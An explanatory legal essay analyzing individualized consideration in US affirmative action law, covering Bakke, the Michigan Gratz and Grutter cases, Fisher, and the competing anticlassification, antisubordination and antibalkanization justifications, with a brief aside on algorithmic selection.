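# Anticlassification and antibalkanization as justifications for individualized consideration in affirmative action and algorithmic decisions

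## Individualized consideration: the rule, the cases and the rival principles

Individualized consideration was a condition that US constitutional law placed on selective universities that considered race in admissions. Admissions staff had to judge each applicant as a whole person. Race could be one factor in that judgment but could carry no fixed weight. Supreme Court Justice Lewis Powell set out the idea in 1978, a majority of the Court adopted it in 2003, and it governed admissions until 2023. It limited affirmative action, which means policies that take membership of a disadvantaged group into account to raise that group's share of places, jobs or contracts.

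Suppose that in 2002 the University of Michigan rejected two white applicants, one to its undergraduate college and one to its law school. The college applicant learns that the admissions office scored every file on a 150-point scale and gave some other applicants 20 points for their race. The law school applicant learns only that race was one factor among many. The school never gave race a fixed weight, so nobody can tell him how much it counted in his case. On the same day in June 2003, the Supreme Court struck down the college's policy and upheld the law school's.

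The two results seem odd together, because both policies favored the same groups (Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants) and the university defended both by arguing that a diverse student body improves everyone's education. The college applicant at least knew what had happened to her. Years earlier, the legal scholar Kenneth Karst (1986), in *Regents of University of California v. Bakke*, had written that one attraction of vagueness is that no rejected applicant can blame a preference for her rejection when its limits are unclear. Karst considered this a triumph as a political solution. Whether it is also a good constitutional reason depends on what the rule was protecting.

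### Equal protection and its tests

Under the Fourteenth Amendment, no state may "deny to any person within its jurisdiction the equal protection of the laws," and the courts hold the federal government to the same standard. The standard also applies to most private universities through Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids racial discrimination by anyone who takes federal money. The Civil Rights Project's *Reaffirming Diversity* (2003), a joint statement by law professors on the Michigan cases, notes that almost every American college takes such money.

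The equal protection guarantee allows some unequal treatment. Tax law, for example, treats rich and poor differently, and judges rarely object. But every racial classification by government must pass strict scrutiny, whichever group gains from it. A racial classification is a rule or decision that treats a person differently according to the racial group they are assigned to. To pass strict scrutiny, the government must show that it has a compelling purpose and that its means are narrowly tailored to it.

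In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the law school case, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor explained why the U.S. Supreme Court applies strict scrutiny to racial classifications. Without a searching inquiry, she wrote, judges cannot tell a benign classification from one that rests on notions of racial inferiority or on simple racial politics. Strict scrutiny is meant to "smoke out" illegitimate classifications, but she insisted that a policy could survive it.

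Narrow tailoring is the half of the test that matters most here. It requires that a policy use race no more than its purpose needs, and in an acceptable form. Amount and form are separate demands, and a policy can satisfy one while failing the other. The scholars writing for the Civil Rights Project counted five things that a university had to show after 2003:

- every applicant competes for every seat;
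- the review is flexible and individualized;
- the university has considered alternatives that do not use race;
- the burden on other applicants is not excessive;
- the policy has an end date.

Most of these requirements have an obvious purpose, since a preference that lasts forever or shuts people out entirely does more harm than a short or partial one. The requirement of individualized review is harder to explain, because a university can meet it without reducing the influence of race on who gets in.

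### Bakke: reserved seats and the plus factor

The requirement of individualized consideration goes back to *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978). Allan Bakke, a white engineer in his thirties, applied twice to the medical school of the University of California at Davis, which rejected him both times. The school reserved 16 of its 100 first-year seats for disadvantaged applicants from designated minority groups. So long as enough minimally qualified minority applicants applied, white applicants could compete for only 84 seats, while minority applicants could compete for all 100.

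The justices wrote six opinions, none of which won a majority. Four justices would have upheld the program as a remedy for the effects of past prejudice. Four would have struck it down under the Civil Rights Act without deciding the constitutional question. Powell cast the fifth vote both to strike down the 16 reserved seats and to lift a state court order that had barred Davis from considering race at all.

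Davis had offered four purposes, and Powell rejected three of them. He thought that making up the historic shortage of minority doctors was racial balancing and unlawful in itself. Remedying discrimination by society at large would, in his view, burden people who bore no responsibility for it. And the program was not designed to supply doctors to communities without them. He accepted the fourth purpose, a diverse student body, and tied it to a university's academic freedom. But he meant diversity of many kinds, with race as only one element, and reserving a fixed number of seats for some races did not serve it. A university could instead treat race as "a 'plus' in a particular applicant's file."

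Powell took Harvard College's admissions program as his model and attached a description of it to his opinion. The description imagines a committee with a few places left choosing among three students. A is the child of a successful Black physician and promises superior academic work. B is also Black, grew up in an inner-city ghetto with semi-literate parents, and has weaker grades but has shown energy and leadership. C is white and has extraordinary artistic talent. If Harvard has already admitted many students like A and few like B, it might prefer B, or A if the reverse is true. C's talent might give him an edge over both.

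In this description, how much race adds to A's file depends on everything else in the file and on who is already in the class. A point system, by contrast, adds the same amount for an attribute whatever else is in the file or the class. Powell accepted that a university might give race more weight than some other qualities, but he identified the Davis program's "principal evil" as its denial of a right to individualized consideration.

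No other justice joined the part of his opinion about diversity. Universities across the country nonetheless revised their admissions policies to follow it, and the lower courts disagreed for 25 years about whether it was law.

### The Michigan index, with numbers

Michigan's undergraduate college used more than one method to favor minority applicants before it adopted a points system. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), counselors in 1995 and 1996 looked up each applicant in tables of grades against test scores, with different instructions for minority and other applicants. Counselors were to postpone a decision on Jennifer Gratz, a white applicant for 1995, but to admit a minority applicant with the same grades and test scores. In 1998 the college replaced the tables with a points-based "selection index," and the university conceded that this had changed "only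 the mechanics, not the substance" of how it used race.

The index had a maximum of 150 points. Applicants with 100 or more were generally admitted. Those with 95 to 99 were admitted or postponed, those with 90 to 94 were postponed or admitted, those with 75 to 89 were delayed or postponed, and those with 74 or fewer were delayed or rejected. The Michigan Daily (2003), the student newspaper, printed a full breakdown of the points a few months before the Court ruled.

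The table applies that breakdown to two invented applicants, Dale, who is white, and Robin, who is Black. Both are Michigan residents, and their records are identical except for race.

| Attribute | Points available | Dale | Robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school grades | 40 to 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Academic strength of the school | up to 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Difficulty of courses taken | −4 to 8 | 2 | 2 |
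| SAT or ACT score | up to 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Michigan residence | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Home in an underrepresented Michigan county | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent who attended Michigan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Essay | up to 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Personal achievement | up to 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Community service | up to 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Underrepresented minority, disadvantaged background or school, recruited athlete, or other special circumstances | 20 | 0 | 20 |
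| **Total** | **150** | **89** | **109** |

(The nonacademic rows add up to 53, but the college capped them at 40.)

Robin is admitted, while Dale has to wait and may hear in the spring that the class is full. Suppose Dale is also a brilliant painter. The index could add at most 5 points for that, which would raise Dale's total from 89 to 94 and still leave the decision open. If Dale were instead a recruited athlete or came from a disadvantaged high school, the total would be 109, the same as Robin's. If Robin also came from that disadvantaged school, Robin's total would stay at 109, because applicants could receive the 20 points only once, however many of the conditions they met. Robin's race would then add nothing to the total.

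The university preferred to judge the size of the 20 points against the whole 150-point scale. *Statement by University of Michigan President Mary Sue Coleman* stressed that 110 of the 150 points rewarded academic factors. Jonathan Alger, one of the university's lawyers, told The Michigan Daily that 20 points out of 150 could not be the overwhelming factor and that "the Supreme Court is unlikely to fix in on a particular number."

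Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for a five-justice majority, compared the 20 points with the 100 that secured admission and called them one-fifth of what an applicant needed. They look even larger in other comparisons, since they exceeded the 12 points for a perfect test score and equaled half the difference between the weakest and strongest grades on the scale. Their effect on any one applicant, however, depended on how far the rest of the file left him or her from the cutoff. They changed nothing for someone who had 115 points without them, but they determined whether Robin was admitted.

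In *Gratz*, Rehnquist objected both to the number of points and to the way the college awarded them. It gave them automatically, he wrote, and a counselor checked only whether the applicant belonged to one of the groups. This made race decisive for virtually every minimally qualified minority applicant. He applied the index to Harvard's three students. A and B would each get 20 points for being Black, and nobody would ask how their lives differed. C would get at most 5 points for artistic talent, even if it rivaled Monet's. O'Connor, who joined the majority, called the system "a nonindividualized, mechanical one." The vote was 6 to 3, with Justice Stephen Breyer agreeing on the result.

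The evidence that race was decisive is weaker than Rehnquist suggested. Nobody disputed that the university admitted virtually every qualified minority applicant, but Justice David Souter pointed out in dissent that this might only mean that few qualified minority students applied, or that mainly strong ones chose to apply. The record could not show which explanation was correct. The objection that the bonus was automatic holds either way, because it concerns how the college reached its decisions and would apply equally to a bonus of 5 points or 20.

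The college allowed one exception to its point system. From 1999, a counselor could flag a file for a review committee, which could disregard the points. A Michigan resident needed 80 points to qualify, so Dale, with 89, could get a second look if a counselor noticed something in the file. Robin could not, because Robin's points had already secured admission. Rehnquist likewise observed that nobody would ever consider student A, the applicant helped by the preference, as an individual. He also found that the committee saw only a minority of files. When the university argued that it had too many applications to read each one the way the law school did, he answered that administrative difficulty does not make an otherwise defective system constitutional.

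### The same applicants at the law school

After four years of college, Dale and Robin apply to Michigan's law school, again with matching grades and test scores. The school received more than 3,500 applications a year for about 350 places. Under the policy its faculty adopted in 1992, as *Grutter* describes it, an official reads the whole file: transcript, admission test, personal statement, letters of recommendation, and an essay on what the applicant would contribute to the school. No score guarantees or rules out admission.

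The official may count Robin's race in Robin's favor because the school wanted a "critical mass" of minority students, enough that none would feel isolated or like a spokesperson for their race. The dean, Jeffrey Lehman, testified that race played no role in some files and was decisive in others. Dale can compete in other ways. The policy's examples included having lived abroad, speaking several languages, overcoming hardship and succeeding in another career, and the school often admitted white applicants with lower grades and scores than minority applicants it rejected. But if Dale has nothing like this to show, the school would probably admit Robin and reject Dale, as the college would, though nobody, including the official, could say how many points Robin's race was worth.

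O'Connor wrote for a majority of five that the school conducted "a highly individualized, holistic review" and gave no "mechanical, predetermined" bonuses for race. Her general rule was that "truly individualized consideration demands that race be used in a flexible, nonmechanical way." A university could not make race the defining feature of an application. She expected that in 25 years universities would no longer need racial preferences.

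Race did not necessarily matter less at the law school. O'Connor's opinion cites testimony by the school's own statistical expert, Stephen Raudenbush, about the applicants of 2000. The school had admitted 35 percent of its minority applicants that year. He predicted that without any use of race it would have admitted 10 percent, and minority students would have made up 4 percent of the entering class instead of 14.5 percent. The expert for Barbara Grutter, the rejected white applicant who brought the case, compared applicants with similar grades and test scores and called minority status "an extremely strong factor," though he conceded that it was not the predominant one.

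The preference was therefore large, and a statistician could measure it across the whole applicant pool, but no one could identify it in a single file. The four dissenters thought the flexibility was a pretense. Justice Antonin Scalia called the talk of critical mass a sham to cover racially proportionate admissions. O'Connor replied that the minority share of the class had varied between 13.5 and 20.1 percent from 1993 to 1998, too much for a quota. Her reply answers the charge of a quota but does not show that the preference was small, and the size of the preference cannot be what distinguished the two Michigan cases.

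The university then kept its racial preference in a new form. Education Week (2003) reported that the college had replaced its points with a fuller reading of each applicant's background, academic strengths and personal characteristics, including race. Michigan's voters ended the preference in 2006 by banning affirmative action at the state's public universities.

The Court last upheld an admissions program under the rule in *Fisher v. University of Texas at Austin* (2016). A Texas law filled up to three-quarters of the freshman class with students from the top of each high school in the state, by class rank alone. For the remaining places, the university combined an academic index with a personal achievement index. Readers scored the whole file from 1 to 6 and could weigh race as one of several circumstances. Abigail Fisher, a white applicant for admission in 2008, argued that considering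 race was unnecessary because the class-rank law already brought in minority students. The Court disagreed, 4 to 3. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who had dissented in the law school case, wrote the opinion and repeated a lower court's description of race as "a factor of a factor of a factor."

The Texas case shows how narrow the objection to numbers was. The university's readers scored applicants, the scores went into an index, and staff set a cutoff without seeing anyone's race. The Court accepted this process, which assigned no number to race.

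### Three principles

Judges and scholars have three main accounts of what equal protection is for, and each gives a different reason why racial discrimination is wrong.

Anticlassification is the principle that classifying individuals by race is wrong, whatever the purpose. Justice Clarence Thomas took this position in *Gratz*, writing that the Constitution categorically prohibits racial discrimination in admissions. The principle is attractive because it protects individuals regardless of their group, so judges need not decide which groups deserve help or for how long. Critics object that it puts a segregation law and a minority scholarship in the same category. Thomas's strict version also cannot justify individualized consideration, since the law school classified applicants by race just as the college did. Anyone who wants to base the rule on anticlassification needs a milder version,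 in which some uses of race classify people less than others do.

Antisubordination is the principle that discrimination is wrong because it creates or preserves a group's lower status. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued from it in her dissent in the same case. She wrote that measures that burden a group long denied full citizenship should not be classed with measures that hasten the end of entrenched discrimination. As evidence that equality was still far off, she cited 2001 unemployment rates of 4.2 percent among white Americans and 8.7 percent among Black Americans. She thought courts should still look closely, both to catch harmful policies presented as helpful and to stop preferences so large that they unduly limit other people's opportunities. The principle is difficult to apply because someone has to decide which groups are subordinate and when they have stopped being so.

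Antibalkanization is the principle that government may pursue racial equality only in forms that do not unduly provoke group resentment or division. The legal scholar Reva Siegel coined the name, but the concern is plain in the Court's opinions. Powell worried about resentment in 1978. In *Grutter*, O'Connor quoted an earlier warning about "a politics of racial hostility" and also wrote that the path to leadership must be "visibly open" to people of every race. The principle can therefore support or limit the use of race in admissions, because a law school with almost no Black students can divide a country, and so can a crude preference. Its application depends heavily on the salience of race, which is how visible race is to the people affected as a reason for a decision. One worry is that the principle makes one person's chances depend on how other people would feel.

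The three principles lead to different conclusions about the admissions index in which Michigan's undergraduate college gave underrepresented minority applicants 20 points. A strict believer in anticlassification would hold the index unlawful, along with any redesign that still counts race. A defender of antisubordination would uphold it as it stands, provided the preference is not excessive, and would not object to publishing the number. On the antibalkanization view, the index is unlawful in that form, but the college may still seek the same students through a review like the law school's, in which one applicant cannot count the points another received for race.

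Only the last of these answers, antibalkanization, clearly matches what the Court did in 2003. The Court would have struck down both Michigan policies under strict anticlassification and probably upheld both under antisubordination. This supports antibalkanization as an explanation, but not conclusively, since a milder form of anticlassification might lead to the same two rulings.

The Court ended race-conscious admissions in 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The choice between anticlassification and antibalkanization still matters, partly because universities may still consider what applicants write about race. The University of Michigan's *Affirmative Action is Not Used in the Selection Process* explains that this includes living with race as a challenge or an inspiration. The choice also matters because more and more selection uses software, and a statistical model that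 uses race gives it a numerical weight, whether or not anyone publishes that weight. If the college's mistake in 2003 was to classify people by race, such a model repeats it even when no applicant learns the weight. If the mistake was to let rejected applicants see the 20 points, a hidden weight might be safer.

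## The anticlassification argument for individualized consideration

Anyone who defends the 2003 rulings on anticlassification grounds has to identify a wrong that Michigan's college did to its applicants, not to society at large, and that the law school did not do to its own. Jennifer Gratz and Barbara Grutter sued over how the university had treated them, and neither had to show that its policies divided the country. The Harvard law professor Benjamin Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), notes that arguments from respect for individuals fit this feature of the law better than arguments from divisiveness do. It is clear why a person insulted by a racial classification may sue, but a plaintiff suing over division would only be standing in for the public.

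### The argument in steps

The pieces of the argument lie scattered through several opinions. Put together, they run like this:

1. Equal protection belongs to persons, not groups.
2. Government wrongs a person when it treats that person as a specimen of a racial group, so that membership settles something about them whatever else is true of them.
3. An admissions office that gives race a fixed weight does exactly this. Every member of the group gets the same credit, and no fact about the person can change it.
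4. In a holistic review, the reader can let the other facts in a file change what race counts for.
5. So only the holistic review treats the applicant as an individual.

A little notation shows what the fourth step claims. Let *x* stand for everything in a file except race, and let *f*(*x*) be the points it earns. Under Michigan's index a white applicant scored *f*(*x*) and a Black applicant with the same file scored *f*(*x*) + 20. The gap is 20 for every *x*. A holistic reader forms a judgment *g*(*x*, race), and the gap between *g*(*x*, Black) and *g*(*x*, white) can be large for one file and close to zero for another. Statisticians call this an interaction. (The index had one of its own, since an applicant who already had the 20 points for a disadvantaged school got nothing more for race. But that was a rule about adding up. Nobody had looked at the file and judged what race meant in it.)

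The claim that equal protection belongs to persons and not groups can help minority plaintiffs as well as white ones. Patrick Shin (2016), in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons Over Groups*, gives the example of *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), in which four Black employees had failed a written examination required for promotion to supervisor. Their employer argued that minority candidates as a group had lost nothing overall, because it had promoted them from the eligibility list at a much higher rate than white candidates. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the law protected the individual employee, however well the employer had treated others in the group.

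### Why accuracy is no defense

Selection is impossible without generalizing. A university that rejects everyone who did not finish high school will turn away a few people who would have done well, and nobody thinks it has violated their rights. Why should an accurate generalization about race or sex be different? The two most relevant cases are about sex.

In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the law as a road safety measure, citing statistics that 2 percent of young men and 0.18 percent of young women had been arrested for drunk driving. The rate for men was about eleven times as high, so the legislators were right about which sex was the greater danger. But the law also stopped the 98 percent of young men with no such arrest from buying beer. The Court struck it down under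 a test for sex classifications that is less demanding than strict scrutiny, reasoning that a correlation of 2 percent was too weak for the state to use maleness as a proxy for drunk driving.

That ruling leaves open what would happen if the correlation were strong. *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) comes closer to an answer. The department made its female employees pay more into the pension fund than its male employees, because women on average live longer and draw more from it. The statistics were sound, and no examination could reveal which women would die early and so pay extra without drawing more. The Court still ruled against the department. As Shin reports, it held that "even a true generalization about the class" cannot justify disqualifying an individual whom the generalization does not fit.

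*Manhart* was decided under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which governs employment, and not under the Constitution. Congress can forbid employers to act on accurate averages even if the equal protection guarantee does not. But judges later brought the case's language into constitutional law, as one can trace through Eidelson's footnotes. The opinion had objected to treating individuals "as simply components of a racial, religious, sexual, or national class." Justice Thurgood Marshall quoted those words in another pension case in 1983. Justice O'Connor, who later wrote the opinion upholding the law school's individualized review, turned them into a command to the government in a 1990 dissent about broadcasting licenses, and in 1995 a majority made that command central to equal protection.

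These precedents also count against individualized consideration, because in both cases the remedy was to stop using sex. Nothing in *Manhart* suggests that the department could have made its plan lawful by treating sex as one flexible factor alongside smoking and family history. If the same reasoning governs race in admissions, the law school should have lost as well.

Predicting something about a person also differs from preferring that person for another reason. Shin separates two rules that judges tend to treat as one. His Individual Consideration rule forbids justifying someone's treatment by an inference from their race, sex or other legally protected group. His Individual Priority rule forbids justifying it by the expected benefit to such a group, or by greater equality between groups. The pension plan broke the first rule, while the employer in *Teal* tried to answer four people's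 claims by pointing to the group's overall success.

Whether a racial preference breaks either rule depends on the reason for it. A college that admits Robin because it assumes a Black student will hold certain opinions is drawing an inference from race, much as the pension department drew one from sex. Shin thinks this denies Robin's capacity to think otherwise. A college might instead believe that a racially mixed class reduces prejudice and improves learning for everyone in it. That is a prediction about the class and assumes nothing about Robin's opinions. Shin sees some risk that the college would be using Robin as a means to these benefits, but he thinks this need not be disrespectful so long as the college also values its students for qualities that depend on their own choices.

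This distinction is useful, but it does not separate the two Michigan programs, because both had the same purpose of securing the educational benefits of diversity. If that purpose is a defense against the charge of stereotyping for the law school, it is also one for the college.

### One word, "simply"

Strict anticlassification condemns both programs, so it avoids this difficulty. The law school's officials noted Robin's race and counted it, and for Justice Thomas that was enough to condemn the program. He wrote in the law school case that when government makes race relevant to benefits and burdens, it "demeans us all." Eidelson noticed that Thomas also omits the word "simply" when he quotes the famous command, so in his version the government must treat citizens as individuals "and not as members" of racial groups.

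If the Constitution forbids treating people *simply* as members of a race, an official may consider an applicant's race as long as the official also considers other things, which is a fair description of individualized consideration. Without the word "simply," the rule would bar the official from considering race at all.

Most of the justices did not need a principle that distinguished the two programs, because they voted the same way on both. LibreTexts' *Educational Affirmative Action* lists the dissenters in *Grutter* as Rehnquist, Scalia, Kennedy and Thomas, and all four also voted against the college's program. Stevens, Souter and Ginsburg voted for the university in both cases. Only O'Connor and Breyer voted for one program and against the other. Although Kennedy voted against both programs, he accepted Powell's rule and thought the law school had failed to follow it.

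Anyone who defends a milder version of anticlassification has to explain why some uses of race are less objectionable than others. The wrong could be smaller when race has less effect on who gets in. Or it could depend on whether a school respects each applicant, in which case it might use race heavily and still treat them all properly.

### Which Michigan program used race more

The size of a racial preference mattered in law before 2003, when a central requirement of narrow tailoring was that government use the smallest preference that achieves its purpose. One would therefore expect the Court to uphold whichever Michigan program had the smaller preference, other things being equal.

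Ian Ayres and Sydney Foster (2005), in *Don't Tell, Don't Ask*, found that the law school's program gave larger preferences than the college's. They also tested Rehnquist's complaint that the college's index made race decisive for virtually every minimally qualified minority applicant. They found that race was decisive for a smaller fraction of qualified minority applicants at the college than at the law school.

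An automatic bonus could decide fewer cases than a flexible one. A bonus changes the result only for applicants who would otherwise fall just short, and their number depends on where a school's applicants stand as well as on the size of the bonus. If the university's own expert was right about the law school's applicants in 2000, race decided the outcome for about 25 of every 35 minority applicants the school admitted.

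Other researchers and advocates have reached similar conclusions. In *A Summary of "Systemic Analysis"*, Richard Sander (2006) used logistic regression, a method for estimating how much each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate the weight each Michigan program gave to race and to academic numbers. He found that the law school gave Black applicants a larger boost than the college did, and applied it just as mechanically. Sander is a prominent critic of racial preferences in law schools, and Ayres had co-written a published critique of his work, so their agreement on this point is stronger evidence than agreement between allies. The Center for Individual Rights, which represented Grutter, asserts in *The Law School Admissions System Challenged in Grutter* that acceptance rates differed more by race at the law school than under any of the undergraduate systems that the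 Court struck down. This is weaker evidence, since differences among the applicants can also cause acceptance rates to differ.

Michigan's law school was not alone in combining a flexible review with a large preference. Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), in *What the Students for Fair Admissions Cases Reveal about Racial Preferences*, studied Harvard, whose program Powell had held up as the model. They estimate that admission rates for typical African American applicants were, on average, over four times what they would have been if Harvard had treated them as white. For typical Hispanic applicants the figure was 2.4 times. Arcidiacono had been the challengers' expert witness against Harvard, but the estimates come from Harvard's own admissions data.

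If the wrong grows with the weight given to race, the Court upheld the worse program and struck down the better one. Ayres and Foster do not go quite that far. They fault the reasoning in *Grutter* but say the result was not necessarily wrong, since a larger preference may be the smallest one that works at a particular school. They want courts to return to asking whether the benefits of a preference of a given size outweigh its harms, both overall and at the margin. At the margin, a court would ask what a 20-point bonus achieves that a 15-point bonus would not. This is a coherent way to limit racial classification, but it would replace individualized consideration with a test that depends on the size of the preference, a number the law school never had to produce.

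A defender could say that the relevant difference is in the degree of uniformity. The college gave every member of the group the same credit, however small its effect, while the law school could vary it. This fits the opinions better, but the law school may not have varied the credit in practice. Sander reports that at every law school he studied, one could predict at least 80 percent of decisions, and usually about 90 percent, from an applicant's test score, college grades and race. However, a school that turns down most of its applicants has many easy rejections, which a simple formula will predict correctly. An overall success rate of 90 percent is therefore weak evidence of how officials handled the close files, which is the relevant question. The figures make it harder to take the law school's description of itself on trust, but they don't show that it was false.

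### Staying in the competition

Powell's answer to the rejected applicant did not depend on the size of the preference. A white applicant to Davis could never compete for the reserved seats. Under a flexible plus factor, the same applicant competes for every seat, and if someone else wins, the school has at least compared the two. On this view, applicants have a right to be compared with one another but not to any particular chance of admission.

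Shin doubts that white applicants' real grievance is being barred from competing for some seats. He observes that this lowers their chances of admission, but so does any holistic preference that works, and a heavy preference could lower them more than a modest quota. Suppose 900 white and 100 minority applicants want 100 places. One college reserves 8 places for minority applicants and gives the other 92 to white applicants, admitting 10.2 percent of them. Another reserves no places but counts race heavily enough to admit 16 minority applicants. White applicants can compete for every place there, but only 9.3 percent of them are admitted.

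They do get something in exchange. At the second college, an applicant with an unusual record can compete for every place, whereas at the first that applicant can never win one of the 8 reserved places, however good the record is. This benefit explains why Powell thought reserved seats were different in kind.

It explains the ruling against the index much less well. Michigan's college reserved no seats. Dale competed with Robin for every one of them and could have earned the same 20 points in other ways. At most, one could fairly complain that the competition left too little room for some kinds of merit, such as a gift for painting, but that complaint is about the points for painting.

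### What respect requires

The remaining reply is that how officials reach a decision matters as well as what they decide, and that the size of a preference and the number of open seats are irrelevant. Suppose one official reads Robin's essay and counts race because of what it has meant in Robin's life, while another sees a ticked box and adds 20 points. Both admit Robin, but only the first has taken any interest in who Robin is. If this is right, the finding that race weighed more at the law school is no objection.

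Whether the reply succeeds depends on what it means to treat someone as an individual. Eidelson, who addresses this question most carefully, distinguishes a thin sense from a thick one. In the thin sense, it means deciding case by case, with more information and narrower categories. A town treats dogs as individuals in this sense if it tests each one for aggression instead of banning whole breeds. The reason to prefer testing is that it is more accurate, so a ban may be the better policy if testing is expensive or mistakes do little harm.

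He reads Powell's original rule as thin. A school that reserves seats will sometimes reject a white applicant who would have added more to the diversity of the class than the person admitted, just as a breed ban catches some gentle dogs. But the Constitution does not generally guarantee this kind of care. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed New York City's transit authority to refuse to employ anyone receiving methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction, even though it thought this blanket rule was probably unwise compared with considering each applicant individually. A justification for individualized consideration has to explain why carelessness about methadone patients is permissible and carelessness about race is not. It also has to explain why Rehnquist refused to accept Michigan's shortage of time as an excuse, since limited time or money is a good reason to accept less than perfect accuracy.

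In the thick sense, treating someone as an individual means respecting their individuality. Eidelson cites a patient who wished her doctor had treated her as an individual and not as her weight. She might have said this even if every medical decision had been correct. He argues that people are individuals in the relevant sense because they make choices and so partly shape their own lives. To respect this, a decision-maker has to give reasonable weight to evidence of those choices when it is relevant and reasonably available. An employer fails to do this if they reject a man for an old conviction and ignore clear evidence that he has rebuilt his life.

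On this view, respect is a duty to take relevant facts about a person into account. It never requires anyone to ignore a true and relevant fact, including a person's race, and sometimes requires attention to race. Eidelson's example is a graduate school that treats close relationships with professors as a sign of initiative. Experiments show that professors are more likely to answer white men who approach them. The same record therefore reflects more initiative in a Black woman than in a white man, and a committee that does not know the applicants' race will misjudge both.

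This is the best available support for the fourth step of the argument, because race here changes what another fact in the file means. A flat 20-point bonus cannot make that correction, because a student who never approached a professor gets as many points as one who tried ten times and got one reply.

Yet the same account counts less against Michigan's index than one might expect. Most of the index's points rewarded academic work, which reflects years of effort and choice. If Sander is right, the college gave more weight than the law school did to writing samples and extracurricular activities. A college that wanted to respect its applicants' self-made characters would have had good reason to raise the 3 points for the essay, but no obvious reason to make the 20 points for race less explicit.

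Eidelson suggests that one could rebuild narrow tailoring on this basis, by requiring a government that considers race to consider the other relevant facts about a person too. He concedes that much of the case law does not fit. The Court usually treats a racial inference as an injury in itself, even when officials also consider other facts, and then asks whether a compelling purpose justifies the injury. *Manhart* also fits his approach poorly. A woman mostly does not choose how long she will live, so it is hard to see how the pension plan slighted her choices, though it plainly treated her as one of a class.

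A fixed racial weight might still be disrespectful because people take it that way. Spitting toward someone is an insult only because of a shared convention, but it is an insult nonetheless. Eidelson accepts that racial distinctions may carry a similar insulting meaning after centuries of abuse. But he thinks judges who block a policy on this ground should do so with regret rather than indignation, because the policy might be harmless if people understood it differently. He also thinks they should avoid comparing affirmative action with white supremacy, because the comparison reinforces the convention.

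This preserves the distinction between the Michigan programs but somewhat weakens the argument. The wrong is still done to a particular applicant, but whether it exists now depends on how the public understands a published 20 points and an unquantified plus. Shin reaches a similar position. He explains the law's hostility to quotas first by the fear that they would deepen racial divisions and breed resentment, though he also mentions the feeling of being reduced to a number.

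## The antibalkanization argument for individualized consideration

If a published 20-point bonus for race does harm because of what people take it to mean, the harm can extend beyond the applicants, since anyone in Michigan could learn that a state college awarded points by race. The antibalkanization argument is therefore primarily about how a policy affects relations between racial groups, and only secondarily about how it affects individual applicants such as Jennifer Gratz.

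The antibalkanization argument is that a country divides when its leading institutions exclude some racial groups. Programs that bring those groups in can also divide it, because people who lose places resent the loss. This resentment is strongest where everyone can see government sorting people by race. Government may therefore work against racial exclusion, so long as it keeps race from becoming salient. A holistic review meets that condition better than a point system, since a rejected applicant cannot look up how much race counted.

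Judges and law professors developed the antibalkanization argument piecemeal over about thirty years. In *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization*, Reva Siegel (2011) brought their work together, named the principle and evaluated it. She argues that swing justices such as Powell and O'Connor held a distinct view centered on social cohesion. They had seemed to waver because observers usually described the disagreement on the Court as a contest between colorblindness and concern for group status.

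### Exclusion divides, and so do some remedies

Few people dispute that exclusion divides, so doing nothing about it can also balkanize. O'Connor wrote in the law school case that citizens of every race must have confidence in the openness of the schools that train their leaders. A New York Review of Books essay on medical school programs cited the 1970 census, in which 2.1 percent of American doctors were Black, and similarly argued that failing to provide doctors whom Black patients trusted would make those patients' existing resentment worse.

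Powell made the claim about remedies in a footnote to his *Bakke* opinion. He wrote that racial classifications that shift benefits and burdens are "likely to be viewed with deep resentment by the individuals burdened." He doubted that telling those individuals they belonged to the dominant majority would console them. He also doubted that there was a single white majority, because most of the groups within it could point to discrimination in their own past. Reva Siegel notes that Justice William Brennan, who voted to uphold the Davis program, had expressed a similar concern a year earlier, when he observed that many people see even a well-meant assignment by race as unjust.

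Powell conflated two ideas in the footnote. He thought it inherently unfair to allocate benefits by skin color, and he thought judges should take seriously the *perception* of unfairness. Inherent unfairness, if there is any, would exist even if nobody minded, so it is an anticlassification concern, and only the perception of unfairness has to do with social peace.

Siegel finds two reasons in the moderates' position for government to care about the resentment of people who are, as a group, better off. If officials ignore this resentment, it may block progress toward equality. It may also be a misdirected complaint about some other inequality. To invent an example, a factory worker's daughter might blame a racial preference for a rejection that had more to do with her underfunded high school.

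In *Hope Dies Last*, David Simson (2022) rejects the account of white resentment behind the antibalkanization argument. He credits the moderate justices with preserving some room for race-conscious programs while the Court was moving toward colorblindness. But he argues that they assumed white Americans broadly accept racial equality and turn hostile mainly when government uses race clumsily. In his view, white hostility comes largely from threats to white people's dominant position, however carefully the government designs its program. Antibalkanization would then let resentful people restrict what the government may do, and the restrictions would grow with their anger.

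A defender of the antibalkanization argument can point out that the Court let Michigan's law school keep a large preference. The Court restricted the school's method but not the result, so resentful people had at most a veto over methods. But the careful method did not prevent resentment. Barbara Grutter sued over it, and Michigan's voters banned the preference three years after the school won. If every effective preference provokes resentment, resentful people could veto each method in turn, and so veto the result.

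Simson, in *When the Mean Is Not Golden*, goes further, arguing that backlash can help. In his account, the Court and civil rights activists refused to slow down to avoid racial conflict after *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation. The white backlash that followed exposed the gap between American ideals and practice so plainly that it prepared the ground for civil rights legislation. The history supports his conclusion better than it supports his claim that the Court refused to slow down. In 1955 the justices told school districts to desegregate "with all deliberate speed," and much of the South did very little for a decade. That concession to white resentment delayed desegregation and did not bring racial harmony.

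Pat Gudridge, who reviewed Siegel's article for the online journal Jotwell in 2013, noticed that Siegel assumes racial conflict is bad, and looked for a specifically legal reason to think so. Most laws provoke resistance, and a court order can be right even if it starts a riot. But law is supposed to replace private hostilities, and it can strengthen those hostilities when it adopts the categories people already fight over. This argument is narrower than a general wish for harmony, because it gives judges a reason to worry about crude racial sorting without requiring them to give in whenever a decision makes people angry.

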